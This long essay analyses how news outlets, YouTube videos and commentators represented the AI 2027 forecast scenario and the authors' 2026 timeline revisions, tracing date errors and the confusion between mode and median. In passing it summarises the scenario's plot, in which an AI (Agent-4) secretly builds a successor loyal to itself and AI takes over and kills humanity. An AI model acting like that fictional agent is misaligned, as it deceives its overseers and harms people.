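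Both can be right, because they mean different kinds of trust. A new channel needs less trust to get strangers to sit through a good story than through an argument. But viewers can check an argument step by step, while they have to trust the authors about why Agent-4 appears in September 2027. The makers' four stated aims were to show that superintelligence is plausible, might come soon, might shape the coming decades, and is not on track to go well. All four claims could be true with superintelligence arriving in 2032, so being vague about the year didn't undermine the makers' aims, and saying that the authors expected it later wouldn't have either.

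The video's makers have only partly answered its critics. Messinger lists "too speculative" and "fear-mongering" among YouTube commenters' complaints but answers neither. She also links to a critique by Matt Reardon, who mainly objected that the video did not make an argument, and notes that he preferred the team's second video. The team seems to have reached a similar view. After two videos, the makers felt they had been circling their central message, so they made a third to go through the whole argument at least once.

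### Titles and other adaptations

The title *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* contains no date and no prediction. It is close to Floyd's second takeaway, that by default people should not expect to be ready when AGI arrives. Someone who sees only the title learns nothing false about AI 2027, since the stronger claims appear only in the video itself.

The video may have had other titles, however. Messinger calls it crucial that the team kept changing titles and thumbnails after launch using YouTube's A/B testing, which shows different versions to different people to find out which works best. She doesn't list the versions, but writes that "grabby" words don't necessarily attract more people. The title the team ended up with is milder than the opening of the script.

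80,000 Hours was more cautious in writing than on screen. Its launch post, *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means*, describes a "possible future" in which AI transforms the world by 2027. There, 80,000 Hours tells readers that AI 2027 is worth taking seriously even if they don't accept all of it, and also calls it one of the most detailed and influential AI forecasts to date. The video's description also uses the phrase "a possible future", followed by the question of how much of it will happen. None of this wording appears in the first minute of the video.

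Species | Documenting AGI, a smaller channel about the dangers of AI, titled its video *AI 2027: A Realistic Scenario of AI Takeover*. It lasts almost 38 minutes, slightly longer than Floyd's video. "Scenario" is accurate, and "takeover" in 2027 is a defensible summary of the race ending. But "realistic" could mean a probability of 5% or 50%, and the title refers to only one of the two endings. People who see only the title could easily think that AI 2027 is just a story about an AI takeover in 2027.

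The same channel has a video called *How AI Takeover Could Happen In 2 Years: A Scenario*. The "could" makes that title more careful, but "in 2 years" means a different date depending on when someone finds the video.

The YouTuber Mithuna titled her video on AI 2027 *AI Made a Movie About Its Own Future*. Messinger says it was 8.1 times as successful as Mithuna's average video and uses this as evidence that the topic itself attracts viewers. The title includes no year or threat, and the word "movie" suggests fiction. So a channel could reach an unusually large audience with AI 2027 without advertising a date for the end of the world.

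## News coverage in 2025, including the BBC's video

Many journalists based their articles about AI 2027 on the website or on what other people had already written about it, rather than on an interview with its authors. Eight such items from 2025 range from a careful description in The Atlantic to an Iowa newspaper column headlined with the claim that everyone would be dead by 2030.

These eight are not a random sample, and they may be more extreme than the coverage as a whole, because striking headlines spread further and are easier to find than dull ones. Comparing them can show what these writers told their readers, but not how common each kind of wording was. Nobody appears to have published a systematic content analysis of the English-language coverage, which would mean collecting articles by a fixed rule and having several people classify each one independently.

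A small review covered nine Chinese-language items from the first few days after AI 2027 was published. One article, which ran on two mainstream Chinese news sites, claimed in its headline that superintelligence takes over the world in 2027, and its timeline left out everything about China. Several writers described AI 2027 as 76 pages long, although the PDF has 71, and the reviewers took this as a sign that the writers were copying from one another. One video covered only the slowdown ending. The most faithful retelling was titled "AI 2027: A Science Fiction Article". The review is not fully independent, because the reviewers thanked Lifland and Larsen for their comments.

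### Which event gets the date

In the earliest of the eight items, the date was when a technology would arrive. Quinn's *AI Superintelligence Could Be Just Two Years Away*, in the trade publication DIGIT, described a timeline for superhuman AI by mid-2027. In a guest post for the technology news site VentureBeat, Gary Grossman, an executive at the public relations firm Edelman, called AGI in 2027 the scenario's "most notable prediction".

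By the summer, some headlines gave a date for the end of humanity. In June, The Week published *Will 2027 be the year of the AI apocalypse?*, a digest of opinions from other publications. On 2 July, Cityview published *We will all be dead by 2030* (2025), a column by the Iowa journalist Douglas Burns. BBC World Service released an eight-minute video, *AI2027* (2025), on 1 August. Three days later, Kanchwala (2025) retold the video for India's Free Press Journal in *Will AI Destroy Humanity In The Next Ten Years?*

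Two other articles were more cautious. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025), in The Atlantic, called AI 2027 a "hypothetical scenario". *Will AI destroy humanity?*, by Tim Sandle in Digital Journal, quoted the AI 2027 authors' admission that they had set themselves an "impossible task".

| Item | Dated event | Wording | Where the date is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Superintelligence in about two years | "Could" in the headline, "predicts" in the text | Headline and text |
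| VentureBeat | AGI in 2027, superintelligence months later | "Prediction" that AGI "will be achieved" | Text |
| The Week | An apocalypse in 2027 (headline), superintelligence by 2027 (text) | A question in the headline, "predicts" and "could emerge" in the text | Headline and text |
| Cityview | Extinction in 2030 | "Will" and "predicts" | Headline and text |
| BBC World Service | AI goes rogue in 2027, extinction within a decade | "Predicting" that AI "will go rogue" | Description and narration |
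| Kanchwala | AI goes rogue in 2027, extinction by 2037 | "Predicts" that AI "will" do both | Ten years in the headline, 2037 in the text |
| *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* | All-powerful AI by 2027 | "Hypothetical scenario" for how this "could" happen | Text |
| Digital Journal | AI becomes a superhuman researcher in 2027 | "Predicts" that AGI "could" change humanity's course | Text |

All of these writers except Wong described AI 2027 with some form of the word "predict". The AI Futures Project begins its own website with "We predict", so the word is weak evidence of how careful a writer was. Whether the writer followed it with "could" or "will" matters more. A prediction that superintelligence *could* emerge by 2027 leaves room for it not to happen, unlike a prediction that AI *will* destroy humanity.

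The headline of Vox's article contains neither a date nor the word "will". QOSHE's *One chilling forecast of our AI future is getting wide attention* (2025), an excerpt from the article, includes a question in its headline about how realistic the forecast is. The article then sets out a hypothetical premise, that AI keeps improving at its recent pace for a few more years, before describing what might follow from it.

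Grossman described exponential progress as "plausible, but not guaranteed", quoted Ali Farhadi's objection that the forecast lacked a scientific basis, and wrote that the forecast might or might not be correct. But he gave a date for AGI, which is not in AI 2027's table of milestones. He also wrote that a "two-year AGI runway" gave people and businesses too little time to adapt, as though the date were settled. His conclusion that a plausible forecast is reason enough to prepare does not depend on a definite date.

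The article in The Week is milder than its headline. It says that superintelligence "could emerge by 2027" and that such systems might pursue goals that conflict with human interests, but it gives no date for a catastrophe. The headline is phrased as a question, but it attaches 2027 to the apocalypse, which in the scenario's race ending comes two and a half years after superintelligence.

By contrast, Cityview's headline is the most extreme of the eight, but Burns's column describes the endings more fully than most of the others. He quotes the passage about biological weapons, including its date of mid-2030, and calls it part of "the most grim scenario". He then quotes three paragraphs of the slowdown ending. Editors often write the headlines for columns, so he may not have chosen this one.

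Burns made a different mistake about dates. He wrote that humans realise they are obsolete "by 2027", but the passage he quoted describes a robot economy and governments that AI has already captured, which happen only after 2027 in the plot.

Sandle's article in Digital Journal was also cautious but got some of the content wrong. He wrote that AI 2027 was a potential trajectory and that predictions become less reliable further ahead. He called OpenBrain an AI system, when it is the company that builds the systems, and described the authors' method as a type of game theory. He named the race and slowdown endings without explaining what happens in either.

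### What the news items left out

The other three questions concern the endings, the difference between mode and median, and the authors' disagreement. The next table covers six of the news items and *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, an essay Gary Marcus published in his Substack newsletter in May 2025. Marcus is an emeritus professor of neuroscience at New York University and a prominent critic of claims about AI.

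| Item | Endings | Medians later than 2027 | Disagreement about dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat | Extinction only | No | No |
| The Week | Neither | No | No |
| Cityview | Both | No | No |
| BBC World Service | Both | No | No |
| Kanchwala | Extinction only | No | No |
| Digital Journal | Names both | No | No |
| Marcus | Extinction, with the other in a footnote | Yes, for most of the forecasters | Yes, among the forecasters |

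Marcus told his readers that all three forecasts in the graph at the start of the timelines supplement allowed for a superhuman coder arriving much later than 2027, even after 2050, and that only one gave it a 50% chance by 2027. He concluded that the supplement showed a superhuman coder *could* arrive in 2027, but not that it *would*. Marcus was one of AI 2027's harshest critics, but he explained its uncertainty about the date better than any of the six news items did. The Week summarised his essay for a much wider readership but left out this explanation.

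Academic writing could be imprecise too. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) wrote that AI 2027 and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* both assert that superintelligence will "almost certainly" destroy humanity or make it obsolete within the next decade. "Obsolete" might cover even AI 2027's slowdown ending, in which a few people and their AI hold most of the power. But "almost certainly" fits the book's title much better than it fits AI 2027. Even Kokotajlo's estimate of a 70% chance of catastrophe is well short of near-certainty.

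### Marcus's criticism and its short versions

Marcus thought that AI 2027 worked as a thriller but failed as a forecast. He praised its aim of getting people to take AI's risks seriously, and wrote that "it's a work of fiction, not a work of science". His most memorable argument was a calculation. He supposed that the plot needs eight unlikely things to happen, gave each a 5% chance, and treated them as independent:

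0.05⁸ ≈ 3.9 × 10⁻¹¹,

or about one in 26 billion.

Marcus called the 5% generous, but the result depends almost entirely on that number. With a 50% chance for each step, the result would be about 0.4%, and with 80% it would be about 17%. The steps also aren't independent, because a company that solved one of these problems would have better AI for working on the next. Even a correct calculation would give only the probability of this particular plot, not of humans losing control of AI.

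His argument about delay is stronger. Every later step in AI 2027 depends on having an AI that is great at helping with AI research by the end of 2025, so a delay there delays the rest. Marcus listed earlier promises that had not been met on time, such as driverless cars by 2017 and a quick fix for chatbots making up facts. He concluded that the scenario underestimates the time left to prepare "by years if not decades". Lifland later graded the 2025 predictions and also found that the story ran too fast, but by a margin that implies a delay of about a year or two.

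Marcus also objected that each new agent appears without an adequate explanation of how anyone could build it. Agent-2 improves by training on synthetic data, examples that AIs generate. This works well for mathematics and programming, he wrote, because a computer can check the answers. Nobody knows how to check an AI's account of what would happen if India and Pakistan fought a war with drones. This problem matters less for the early milestones, which are about coding, than for the race ending, where the AI has to be brilliant at politics and military strategy.

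Marcus used the phrase "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo" for one step in this sequence, from Agent-2 to Agent-3. In January 2026, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that he had used it for the whole narrative. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* was closer, reporting that he had used it for various conclusions in AI 2027. Journalists simplified his criticism much as they had simplified the scenario, dropping the qualifications first. Marcus had also written that he couldn't promise AGI would not arrive within ten years, and that the world wasn't ready for it. The Week reported his view that people almost certainly have many years to prepare, but left out this concession.

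Marcus himself later condensed AI 2027 in a follow-up, *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, describing it as the scenario in which AGI arrives in 2027 and "in short order kills us all". In the race ending, about three years pass between OpenBrain's announcement of AGI and the deaths, and the slowdown ending has no such deaths.

### The BBC World Service video

In its YouTube description, BBC World Service calls AI 2027 a "research paper predicting that artificial intelligence will go rogue in 2027" and cause human extinction within a decade. AI 2027 is a story with research supplements, but "research paper" makes it sound like a scientific study. "Go rogue" fairly describes Agent-4, which secretly works on a successor loyal to itself, as long as viewers don't take it to mean that the AI escapes.

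The video is more balanced than its description. The narrator opens by calling AI 2027 "controversial and influential" and promises to hear from a critic. The narrator then tells the story of the scenario's "race" ending over scenes that the BBC made with text-to-video AI, and says that using it is an experiment. But some of the scenes imitate news coverage, such as one in which a voice reports, "The anger here is palpable," as protesters march against OpenBrain.

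During the story, the narrator uses "predict" six times for AI 2027 or its authors and "imagine" three times, with no clear pattern. In the first half-minute, the narrator says the authors "predict" that humanity will be wiped out, but later says the paper "imagines" the biological weapons. Most viewers probably took the two words to mean the same thing.

The BBC also presented a company's claim as fact. In AI 2027, OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI. In the video, Agent-3 "reaches artificial general intelligence", which the narrator defines as doing all intellectual tasks at least as well as humans. The chapter's title dates this to 2027. Other dates in the chapter titles match the race ending, including superintelligence in late 2027 and a peace deal in 2029.

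Marcus appears at 5:39, about 70% of the way through the video. He says the scenario is "not impossible, but extremely unlikely to happen soon", and that its vividness is useful because it provokes people to think. He likes it as a motivation to consider regulation and international treaties but doubts that events will unfold as it describes. These remarks are closer to his essay than the phrases newspapers quoted, and they give viewers a clear reason to doubt the date. He doesn't mention that most of the authors also expected AGI later.

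Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, explains the other ending at 6:53. In his account, people unplug the most advanced AI and use a safer model to solve the alignment problem, and the AIs they eventually build do the world a lot of good. But he says there is "still a huge danger", because a tiny group of people ends up with enormous power. He says this turns out all right in the story but is still a very scary situation.

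His account matches the AI Futures Project's summary, except that he doesn't mention the deal with the misaligned Chinese AI, which is a reasonable cut for a short clip. The narrator introduces this ending less accurately, saying that it follows if "the AI world" slows down its race. In AI 2027, a committee at one company makes the decision to slow down.

Viewers who watch to the end therefore learn that there are two endings, but not that the authors found the race ending more plausible. The narrator finally calls both endings "fictional scenarios" and says that the gentle transition to abundance predicted by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is arguably just as much like science fiction.

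### How mid-2030 became 2037

The BBC changed an important date in its video, moving the deaths from mid-2030 in AI 2027 to about five years later. Kanchwala then moved them later again.

| Where | Date of the extinction |
|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | "In mid-2030" |
| BBC, opening narration | Within five years of a world "about a decade from now" |
| BBC, narration of the attack | "In the mid-2030s" |
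| BBC, chapter title | 2035 |
| BBC, description | "Within a decade" |
| Free Press Journal, headline | In the next ten years |
| Free Press Journal, text | By 2037 |

The narration has the same later timeline as the chapter title, so the title's 2035 is not a typing error. BBC World Service's narrator says that "Years go by" after the 2029 peace deal, while people live happily under their AI leaders. In AI 2027 this period lasts about a year. The narrator also says that the AI starts sending copies of itself into space by 2040.

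The change has two likely explanations, and both could be true. Someone at the BBC may have misread "mid-2030" as "mid-2030s". Or the date may come from a later passage in the race ending, which Marcus quotes in his essay. That passage describes the Earth "by 2035" as covered in datacentres and laboratories, with humans surviving only as brain scans and genetic records. The video's makers evidently knew the passage, because they used its last line, about a glorious future for Earth-born civilisation that doesn't include humans. They may have mistaken the year in which the story looks back on the extinction for the year in which it happened.

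The opening narration adds to the confusion. It describes a world of ease about ten years from now, around 2035, and says humanity will be wiped out within five years of this. Taken literally, that means extinction could come at any time up to about 2040.

In the BBC's description of the video, AI goes rogue in 2027 and causes extinction "within a decade", which could mean by 2035, counting from the video's release, or by 2037, counting from 2027. Kanchwala wrote that AI would go rogue in 2027 and destroy humanity by 2037, so she probably added ten years to 2027. Her wording is close to the BBC's description, though she could have found the mid-2030s date in the video, which her article includes. In her headline, the extinction comes within ten years of August 2025, two years earlier than the date in her text.

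Kanchwala also left out the slowdown ending, although Larsen explains it in the video she was recommending. She wrote that the AIs were first developed to "optimize global decision-making", which is in neither AI 2027 nor the BBC's narration. In the scenario, OpenBrain builds its agents mainly to speed up AI research. She promised readers "chilling footage of exactly how it will happen", whereas the BBC had called its generated scenes an experiment.

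Between April and August 2025, the date given for the extinction moved seven years later. Careless reading and copying explain these dates better than a wish to exaggerate, because a writer who wanted to frighten people would be unlikely to choose a later date. Getting the date right did not make coverage calmer either. Of the three news items that gave a year for the extinction, only Cityview's gave the correct one, and Cityview told readers in its headline that they would all be dead.

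## How the press reported the authors' revisions in 2026

In early January 2026, the Guardian published an article headlined "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The expert was Daniel Kokotajlo, and the article reported on the AI Futures Model, which he and his colleagues had released at the end of December. The model forecasts when AI will automate coding and how soon superintelligence will follow. It gives no date for the destruction of humanity, which the headline said Kokotajlo had delayed.

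The headline writer may have reasoned that if superintelligence comes later, so does anything it might do. That is a fair inference about the race ending, but the headline presented a revised forecast about programming as news about when everyone might die. The Independent, the Daily Mirror, the Washington Post and the American business magazine Inc also ran articles, and technology trade publications repeated the story.

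### The January articles

The Guardian's article was more careful than its headline. It gave 2027 as the year for fully autonomous coding, but described this as the authors' "most likely" guess and added that some of them had longer timelines. The news items of 2025 had left out both details.

The Independent also called 2027 the most likely year. It quoted a post by Kokotajlo, who wrote that the authors' timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication and were now "a bit longer still", around 2030. He wrote the post in November, before the new model came out, according to the AI Futures Project's dated list of his statements, but the newspaper presented it as his explanation of the December update.

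In its headline, The Independent reported an expert's warning that AI "could be last technology humanity ever builds", next to the words "doom timeline". The expert was Fazl Barez, a senior research fellow at Oxford, not Kokotajlo. Barez meant this could happen if nobody works out how to make AI safe, and he told the newspaper he disagreed with AI 2027's timeline.

The worst errors were in Inc.'s *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (Sheridan, 2026). Sheridan wrote that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027, and that he and his co-authors had "announced" that superintelligence would arrive and destroy humanity by then. In the scenario, April 2027 is one month after OpenBrain builds its superhuman coder, eight months before superintelligence, and more than three years before the deaths. AI 2027 came out in April 2025, so she may have combined the month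 of publication with the year in the title.

eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, published on 7 January 2026, described the authors as "backpedaling". It mentioned the ending in which humanity survives and called AI 2027 one potential future among many. But it reported Kokotajlo as saying that 2027 had been only a "central estimate" when AI 2027 was published. A central estimate usually means a median or an average, whereas his point was that the authors' timelines had extended beyond 2027.

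BTW Media, another trade outlet, wrote that the authors had changed their dates partly because of the "jagged" progress of AI, which is very good at some tasks and poor at others. In Sheridan's article, that explanation comes from Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert who was describing why forecasters in general were moving their dates later. The authors hadn't offered that reason, and their own explanation was largely about the change of model.

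TechCentral.ie moved the extinction from mid-2030 to "the mid-2030s", the same change that the BBC had made five months earlier.

Many of these articles use the same supporting material. Sheridan, eWeek and TechCentral.ie all mention OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Sheridan and eWeek both quote Murray on the practical skills that AI would need for a scenario like AI 2027, but the wording differs, so at least one of them altered the quotation unless he made the same point twice. The writers probably worked from an earlier article rather than the update itself, which would also explain why the same dates appear in so many places.

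### The authors' list of errors

Later in January, the AI Futures Project published its clarification of how the forecasts had changed. It accused the newspapers of three errors:

1. They implied that the authors had been confident that a milestone such as AGI would arrive in 2027.
2. They compared the old modal year with a new figure of a different kind, the date the new model produces when every input is set to its median. The Washington Post also compared the old mode with new medians that Kokotajlo had posted online.
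3. They treated the dates displayed on the new model's website as Kokotajlo's own. Until after the articles came out, the website's default display used Lifland's settings.

The next table shows which outlets the authors accused of which error. They did not give the headline of the Washington Post's article.

| Outlet | Headline | Implied confidence | Compared different kinds of figure | Gave Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view |
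|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Guardian | "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Independent | "AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns in 'doom timeline'" | – | Yes | Yes |
| Inc | "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027—Now He's Changing His Timeline" | Yes | – | – |
| Daily Mirror | "AI expert reveals exactly how long is left until terrifying end of humanity" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
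| The Washington Post | Not given | – | Yes | Yes |

### What a model produces on median settings

The AI Futures Model takes inputs that nobody knows exactly, such as how quickly the length of tasks that AIs can handle is doubling, so a forecaster gives each input a range of values, some more likely than others. The forecaster can then get a single date from the model in two ways.

There are two ways to get a single forecast date from the model. One is a Monte Carlo simulation, in which the computer picks a random value for each input from its range, runs the model, and repeats this many times. The median of the resulting dates is the model's median forecast. The other way is to set every input to its own median and run the model once.

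The two methods can give quite different answers. Suppose that superintelligence requires two stages of work, and that each stage takes one, two or six years with equal probability, whatever happens in the other. (These numbers are invented.) The median for each stage is two years, so a single run on median settings gives four years. But there are nine equally likely combinations:

| | Second stage: 1 year | Second stage: 2 years | Second stage: 6 years |
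|---|---|---|---|
| **First stage: 1 year** | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| **First stage: 2 years** | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| **First stage: 6 years** | 7 | 8 | 12 |

In order, the totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 12, so the median is seven years. In the single run, neither stage has the long delay, but in five of the nine cases at least one does. The single run can also give a longer time than the median. If each stage takes one, five or six years, the single run gives ten years, while the median of the nine totals is again seven.

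The real model seems to have had a similar gap. In January, Lifland's own median for AGI was January 2035, which he said was a year and a half earlier than the model's output, so the model's date was about mid-2036. But the newspapers gave 2034 for superintelligence, a more advanced milestone. If Lifland had not changed his settings much since December, the single run reached superintelligence about two years before half of the simulations had reached AGI.

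Visitors to the model's website could easily miss all this and take its dates as predictions, because the default display showed only one run, with a single date for each milestone.

### How much of the seven-year delay was real

The January articles reported that the forecast for autonomous coding had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s, and the forecast for superintelligence from 2027 to 2034. Only about two and a half of the seven years added to the superintelligence forecast come from Kokotajlo changing his mind. The table breaks down the seven years, treating a year without a month as the middle of that year, as the AI Futures Project does.

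| Part of the reported change | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the year in the title to Kokotajlo's AGI median at publication | 2027 | 2028 | 1 |
| Kokotajlo's change of mind about AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 |
| From his AGI median to the website's date for superintelligence | December 2030 | 2034 | About 3.5 |
| Total | 2027 | 2034 | 7 |

Confusing the mode with the median, the mistake the authors had worried about most, exaggerated the change by only a year. Using another forecaster's settings and a different milestone exaggerated it more. Lifland's AGI median moved by about three and a half years, from 2031 to January 2035, so seven years would have overstated his change as well.

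Nobody can say exactly how far Kokotajlo's forecast had moved on coding, the milestone that most of the articles were about, because he has no median for a superhuman coder on record from April 2025. His January median for the automated coder, an easier milestone, was late 2029. Anyone who attributed "the early 2030s" to him gave a date one to three years later than his own.

The Independent was closer to the actual size of the revision when it reported "about a three-year delay". This figure probably comes from the announcement of the model, which compared the model's date for full coding automation with that of the older models. But in the same sentence the newspaper gave 2034 for superintelligence, more than six years after the scenario's date, and didn't explain why this gap was longer than three years.

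The revision was newsworthy even when reported with the correct figure. When AI 2027 came out, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was a little over three years away. Nine months later it was almost five years away, so the forecast date had moved later by more than three times the time that had passed. The Guardian used "delays" in its headline and was right about the direction of the change, which the authors never denied.

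### Which complaints hold up

The complaint about confidence clearly applies to Inc. It also applies to the Daily Mirror's headline, since no one could have learned "exactly how long is left" from the authors' forecasts. It applies less to the Guardian, which told readers that 2027 was a guess and that some of the authors expected a later date.

The AI Futures Project overstated its efforts when it wrote that it had done its best to make its uncertainty clear. The medians were in a footnote for seven months, and Kokotajlo had used the words "We predict" when he spoke to the New York Times about the end of 2027. But the note about the modal year had been in the main text of the website since 22 November, so journalists writing in January had less excuse for missing it than those who wrote the previous summer.

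The authors conceded a good deal on the second complaint. They called the comparison wrong "but tricky", because they had not reported their new mode or their old medians very prominently. A journalist could find Kokotajlo's median of 2028 in Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, but only by knowing to look there. The Independent had less excuse for measuring the change from 2027, because it had quoted Kokotajlo saying that the authors' timelines were longer than that at publication.

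The third complaint is partly misdirected. The website stated at the top left that the dates used Lifland's settings, so a careful reader could have avoided the mistake. But The Independent attributed 2034 to the group's "new modelling" and gave Kokotajlo's own estimate separately, as around 2030, which is roughly what the authors wanted journalists to do. Sheridan wrote in Inc that "Kokotajlo forecasts superintelligence will land in 2034", which is exactly the error they described, but they did not list Inc under this complaint.

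The most serious mistake in the coverage was Sheridan's claim that AI 2027 had humanity dying by April 2027, and it doesn't fit any of the three categories. The authors wrote only about when AI would reach its milestones. They said they focused on this because the articles had, and that "takeoff", the time between full coding automation and vastly superhuman AI, was at least as important to forecast.

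The figures the newspapers printed also implied a slower takeoff. AI 2027 puts nine months between the superhuman coder and superintelligence. With the website's default settings, the gap was roughly two to four years, which would give governments much more time to react. That difference would have mattered more to most readers than whether the process began in 2029 or 2031. Lifland, however, thought the model's takeoff was too slow.

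### Replies and corrections

In the comments on the AI Futures Project's post, a reader asked whether the authors had contacted the journalists. The authors replied that they had written to each publication's contact address, but only one had answered, and it denied that anything in its article was wrong. The reader advised them to write directly to the reporters and their editors, since messages to a general address are easy to ignore. The authors thought it might help to try again with a link to their clarification.

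No printed correction from any of the five outlets is known. The Independent's article has no correction note.

The authors switched the website's default to Kokotajlo's settings to reduce confusion. This makes people less likely to attribute Lifland's dates to Kokotajlo, but they can still mistake a single run on median settings for a median forecast.

Another commenter suggested adopting a standard vocabulary of probability, in which each term, such as "likely", stands for a fixed range of percentages. This might have prevented some of the false confidence in Inc and the Daily Mirror. It would not have helped with the seven-year delay, where the wording was clear but the two dates measured different things.

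The forecasters had moved their dates, but one of them saw no clear change in the danger. When a reader asked how the probability of doom had changed, he replied that he didn't track it closely, but thought bad news about governance and good news about technical safety had roughly cancelled out. Meanwhile, newspapers were reporting that an expert had pushed back the date for the destruction of humanity, which seemed to imply that the probability had changed too.

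### After the April revision

On 2 April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts earlier again. The AI Futures Project wrote that coding agents had improved faster than it expected over the previous three to five months. That period includes January, when the articles described slower progress and quoted experts on why AGI forecasts were moving later.

It is not yet known whether the five outlets also reported this revision. A reader who had seen only the January articles would still associate Kokotajlo with 2034, about five years later than his new AGI median of mid-2029. After April, the authors' clarification had a note at the top pointing to the newer forecasts.

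*The AI 2027 Scenario*, a blog post of 22 January (not Marcus's essay of almost the same name), gets several plot details wrong, including that China steals from Agent-1 and that everyone dies by the mid-2030s. It mentions neither the second ending nor the authors' revisions. But the blogger treats the story as "just one possible scenario among many" and argues that objecting to its timeline is a small criticism, asking whether adding 20 years would make readers feel much better. Someone who thinks this way has little reason to see a delay of two or three years as good news.

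On The Daily Show, an American satirical news programme, Kokotajlo in 2026 still put the chance of "all humans dead or something similarly bad" at 70%. He had given the same figure for an AI catastrophe on the day AI 2027 came out. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported the appearance in *AI Could Make Humans Obsolete, Pose Extinction Risk, Say Ex-OpenAI Researcher*. The article also gave his guess of "something like five years" for "the threat", but did not say whether he meant AGI, superintelligence or extinction.

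On 9 July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on a new essay from the AI Futures Project. It described AI 2027 only as the group's "first essay", which Vice President JD Vance had read. Neither Axios nor the other two writers said that the scenario had failed or was coming true. Either verdict would have been premature in the summer of 2026, because the events in the 2027 chapters were still in the future. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, the authors estimated that real progress was at 70–90% of the story's pace, which supports neither verdict.

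The new essay, *AI 2040: Plan A*, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making companies more transparent, and spreading power among more companies and countries. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarised Kokotajlo's interview about it for 80,000 Hours, wrote first that the plan "is not a prediction of what will happen" and then that trends suggest superintelligence is only a few years away. Someone who remembers the January headlines and sees only the new title could still think the forecast had been postponed again, this time to 2040.

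## What audiences understood, and experiments on dated stories

No published survey seems to have measured what people believed after they read AI 2027 or watched a video about it. The evidence about its audience consists of comments, blog posts, teaching material and a remark by the American vice president. Psychologists have studied how detailed stories affect people's estimates of probability, but apparently not with AI 2027.

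### Comments, a blog post and a handout

The longest argument in the comments on 80,000 Hours' announcement of its video channel was about job advertisements. Several readers asked why an organisation that warns about superintelligence also advertises jobs at the companies trying to build it. These readers took the danger seriously, and their complaint would be the same whether superintelligence arrived in 2027 or 2032.

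One commenter who liked the video wrote that stories often sensationalise these issues, and gave "AI by 2027 we're all gonna die" as an example. The commenter may have been parodying such stories rather than summarising the video, in which Floyd gives no year for the deaths. Still, the phrase attaches the year in AI 2027's title to deaths that the scenario puts in 2030.

The same confusion appears in *Superintelligence?*, an undated post on a University of Texas website. The blogger had watched a video about AI 2027 and expected progress to stall, because models can't take in enough text at once and extra computing power now brings only small gains. These are relevant objections to superintelligence arriving soon. But the post ends by rejecting a claim that AI 2027 doesn't make: "But the world is ending in two years? Yeah, I don't think so."

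*The Ascent of Artificial Intelligence*, a teacher's lesson notes on the Australian National University's website, makes a different mistake. It recommends AI 2027 as "an attempt to predict" how AI will change the world, and tells students that the story gives a high probability of AI destroying humanity within ten years. The story attaches no probability to either of its endings. The teacher's claim is fairly close to Kokotajlo's own estimate of 70%, but not to Alexander's 20%.

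These examples prove that some people came away with false beliefs, but not how many. People with strong reactions are more likely to write. Suppose that 10% of viewers think AI will kill everyone in 2027, and that they are five times as likely to comment as the other 90%. Their share of the comments would be

(10 × 5) ÷ (10 × 5 + 90) ≈ 36%.

If they were a fifth as likely to comment as other viewers, they would write about 2% of the comments. So the same 10% of viewers could dominate a comment section or barely appear in it. 80,000 Hours also asked people to fill in a feedback form about the video, but people who do so are self-selected too.

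Complaints about the title are even weaker evidence of misreading. The people who complained mostly understood that 2027 was earlier than the authors' median forecasts, and worried about what other people would conclude.

A Swedish survey from before AI 2027 shows what better evidence would require. For *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), researchers invited a random sample of 4,046 adults to say whether and when they expected various effects of AI, including superintelligent machines beyond human control. Despite reminders and paper forms posted to people who had not replied online, only 1,026 (25.4%) answered. They may also differ from those who did not answer, but at least the researchers knew whom they had asked. Repeating the survey now could show whether Swedes' expectations have changed since 2024, but not whether AI 2027 changed them, because people have heard a lot of other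 AI news since then.

### What JD Vance said

Vice President JD Vance mentioned the scenario in an interview on Ross Douthat's podcast, where Kokotajlo had recently been a guest. Vance and Douthat spoke in Rome, where both had come for Pope Leo XIV's inaugural Mass, according to Catholic World Report's *In new interview, JD Vance explains how his Catholic faith informs his political views* (2025).

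Vance told Douthat, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," without naming the paper or its author, and added that he hadn't listened to the podcast. He almost certainly meant AI 2027, since Douthat's interview with Kokotajlo had appeared on 15 May, less than a week before Vance's. Zvi Mowshowitz also took him to mean AI 2027 in *AI #117*, an issue of his newsletter.

In the comments on AI that Mowshowitz quotes at length, Vance gave no year for superhuman AI, no probability, and no view on whether AI could kill everyone. Just before he mentioned the paper, he described a world without cybersecurity, where nobody's bank account is safe, and AI interference with communications in space. His remark "I'm worried about this stuff" referred to those dangers. On the economy, he expected "a relatively slow pace of change", with truck drivers working better hours for higher wages.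 He was more worried about teenagers forming relationships with chatbots.

None of this sounds like someone who had accepted the scenario's timeline, in which AI upends the job market for junior programmers in 2026. Vance came closer to the plot when Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. He said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. In the scenario, OpenBrain's committee faces the same problem in October 2027, but Vance could easily have heard the argument elsewhere.

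Mowshowitz was encouraged by this answer and thought Vance was taking the situation seriously. *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously*, a piece in the American politics newsletter Slow Boring, criticised Vance for offering an abstract, optimistic view of AI and jobs. Both judgements could be right, because they concern different parts of the interview.

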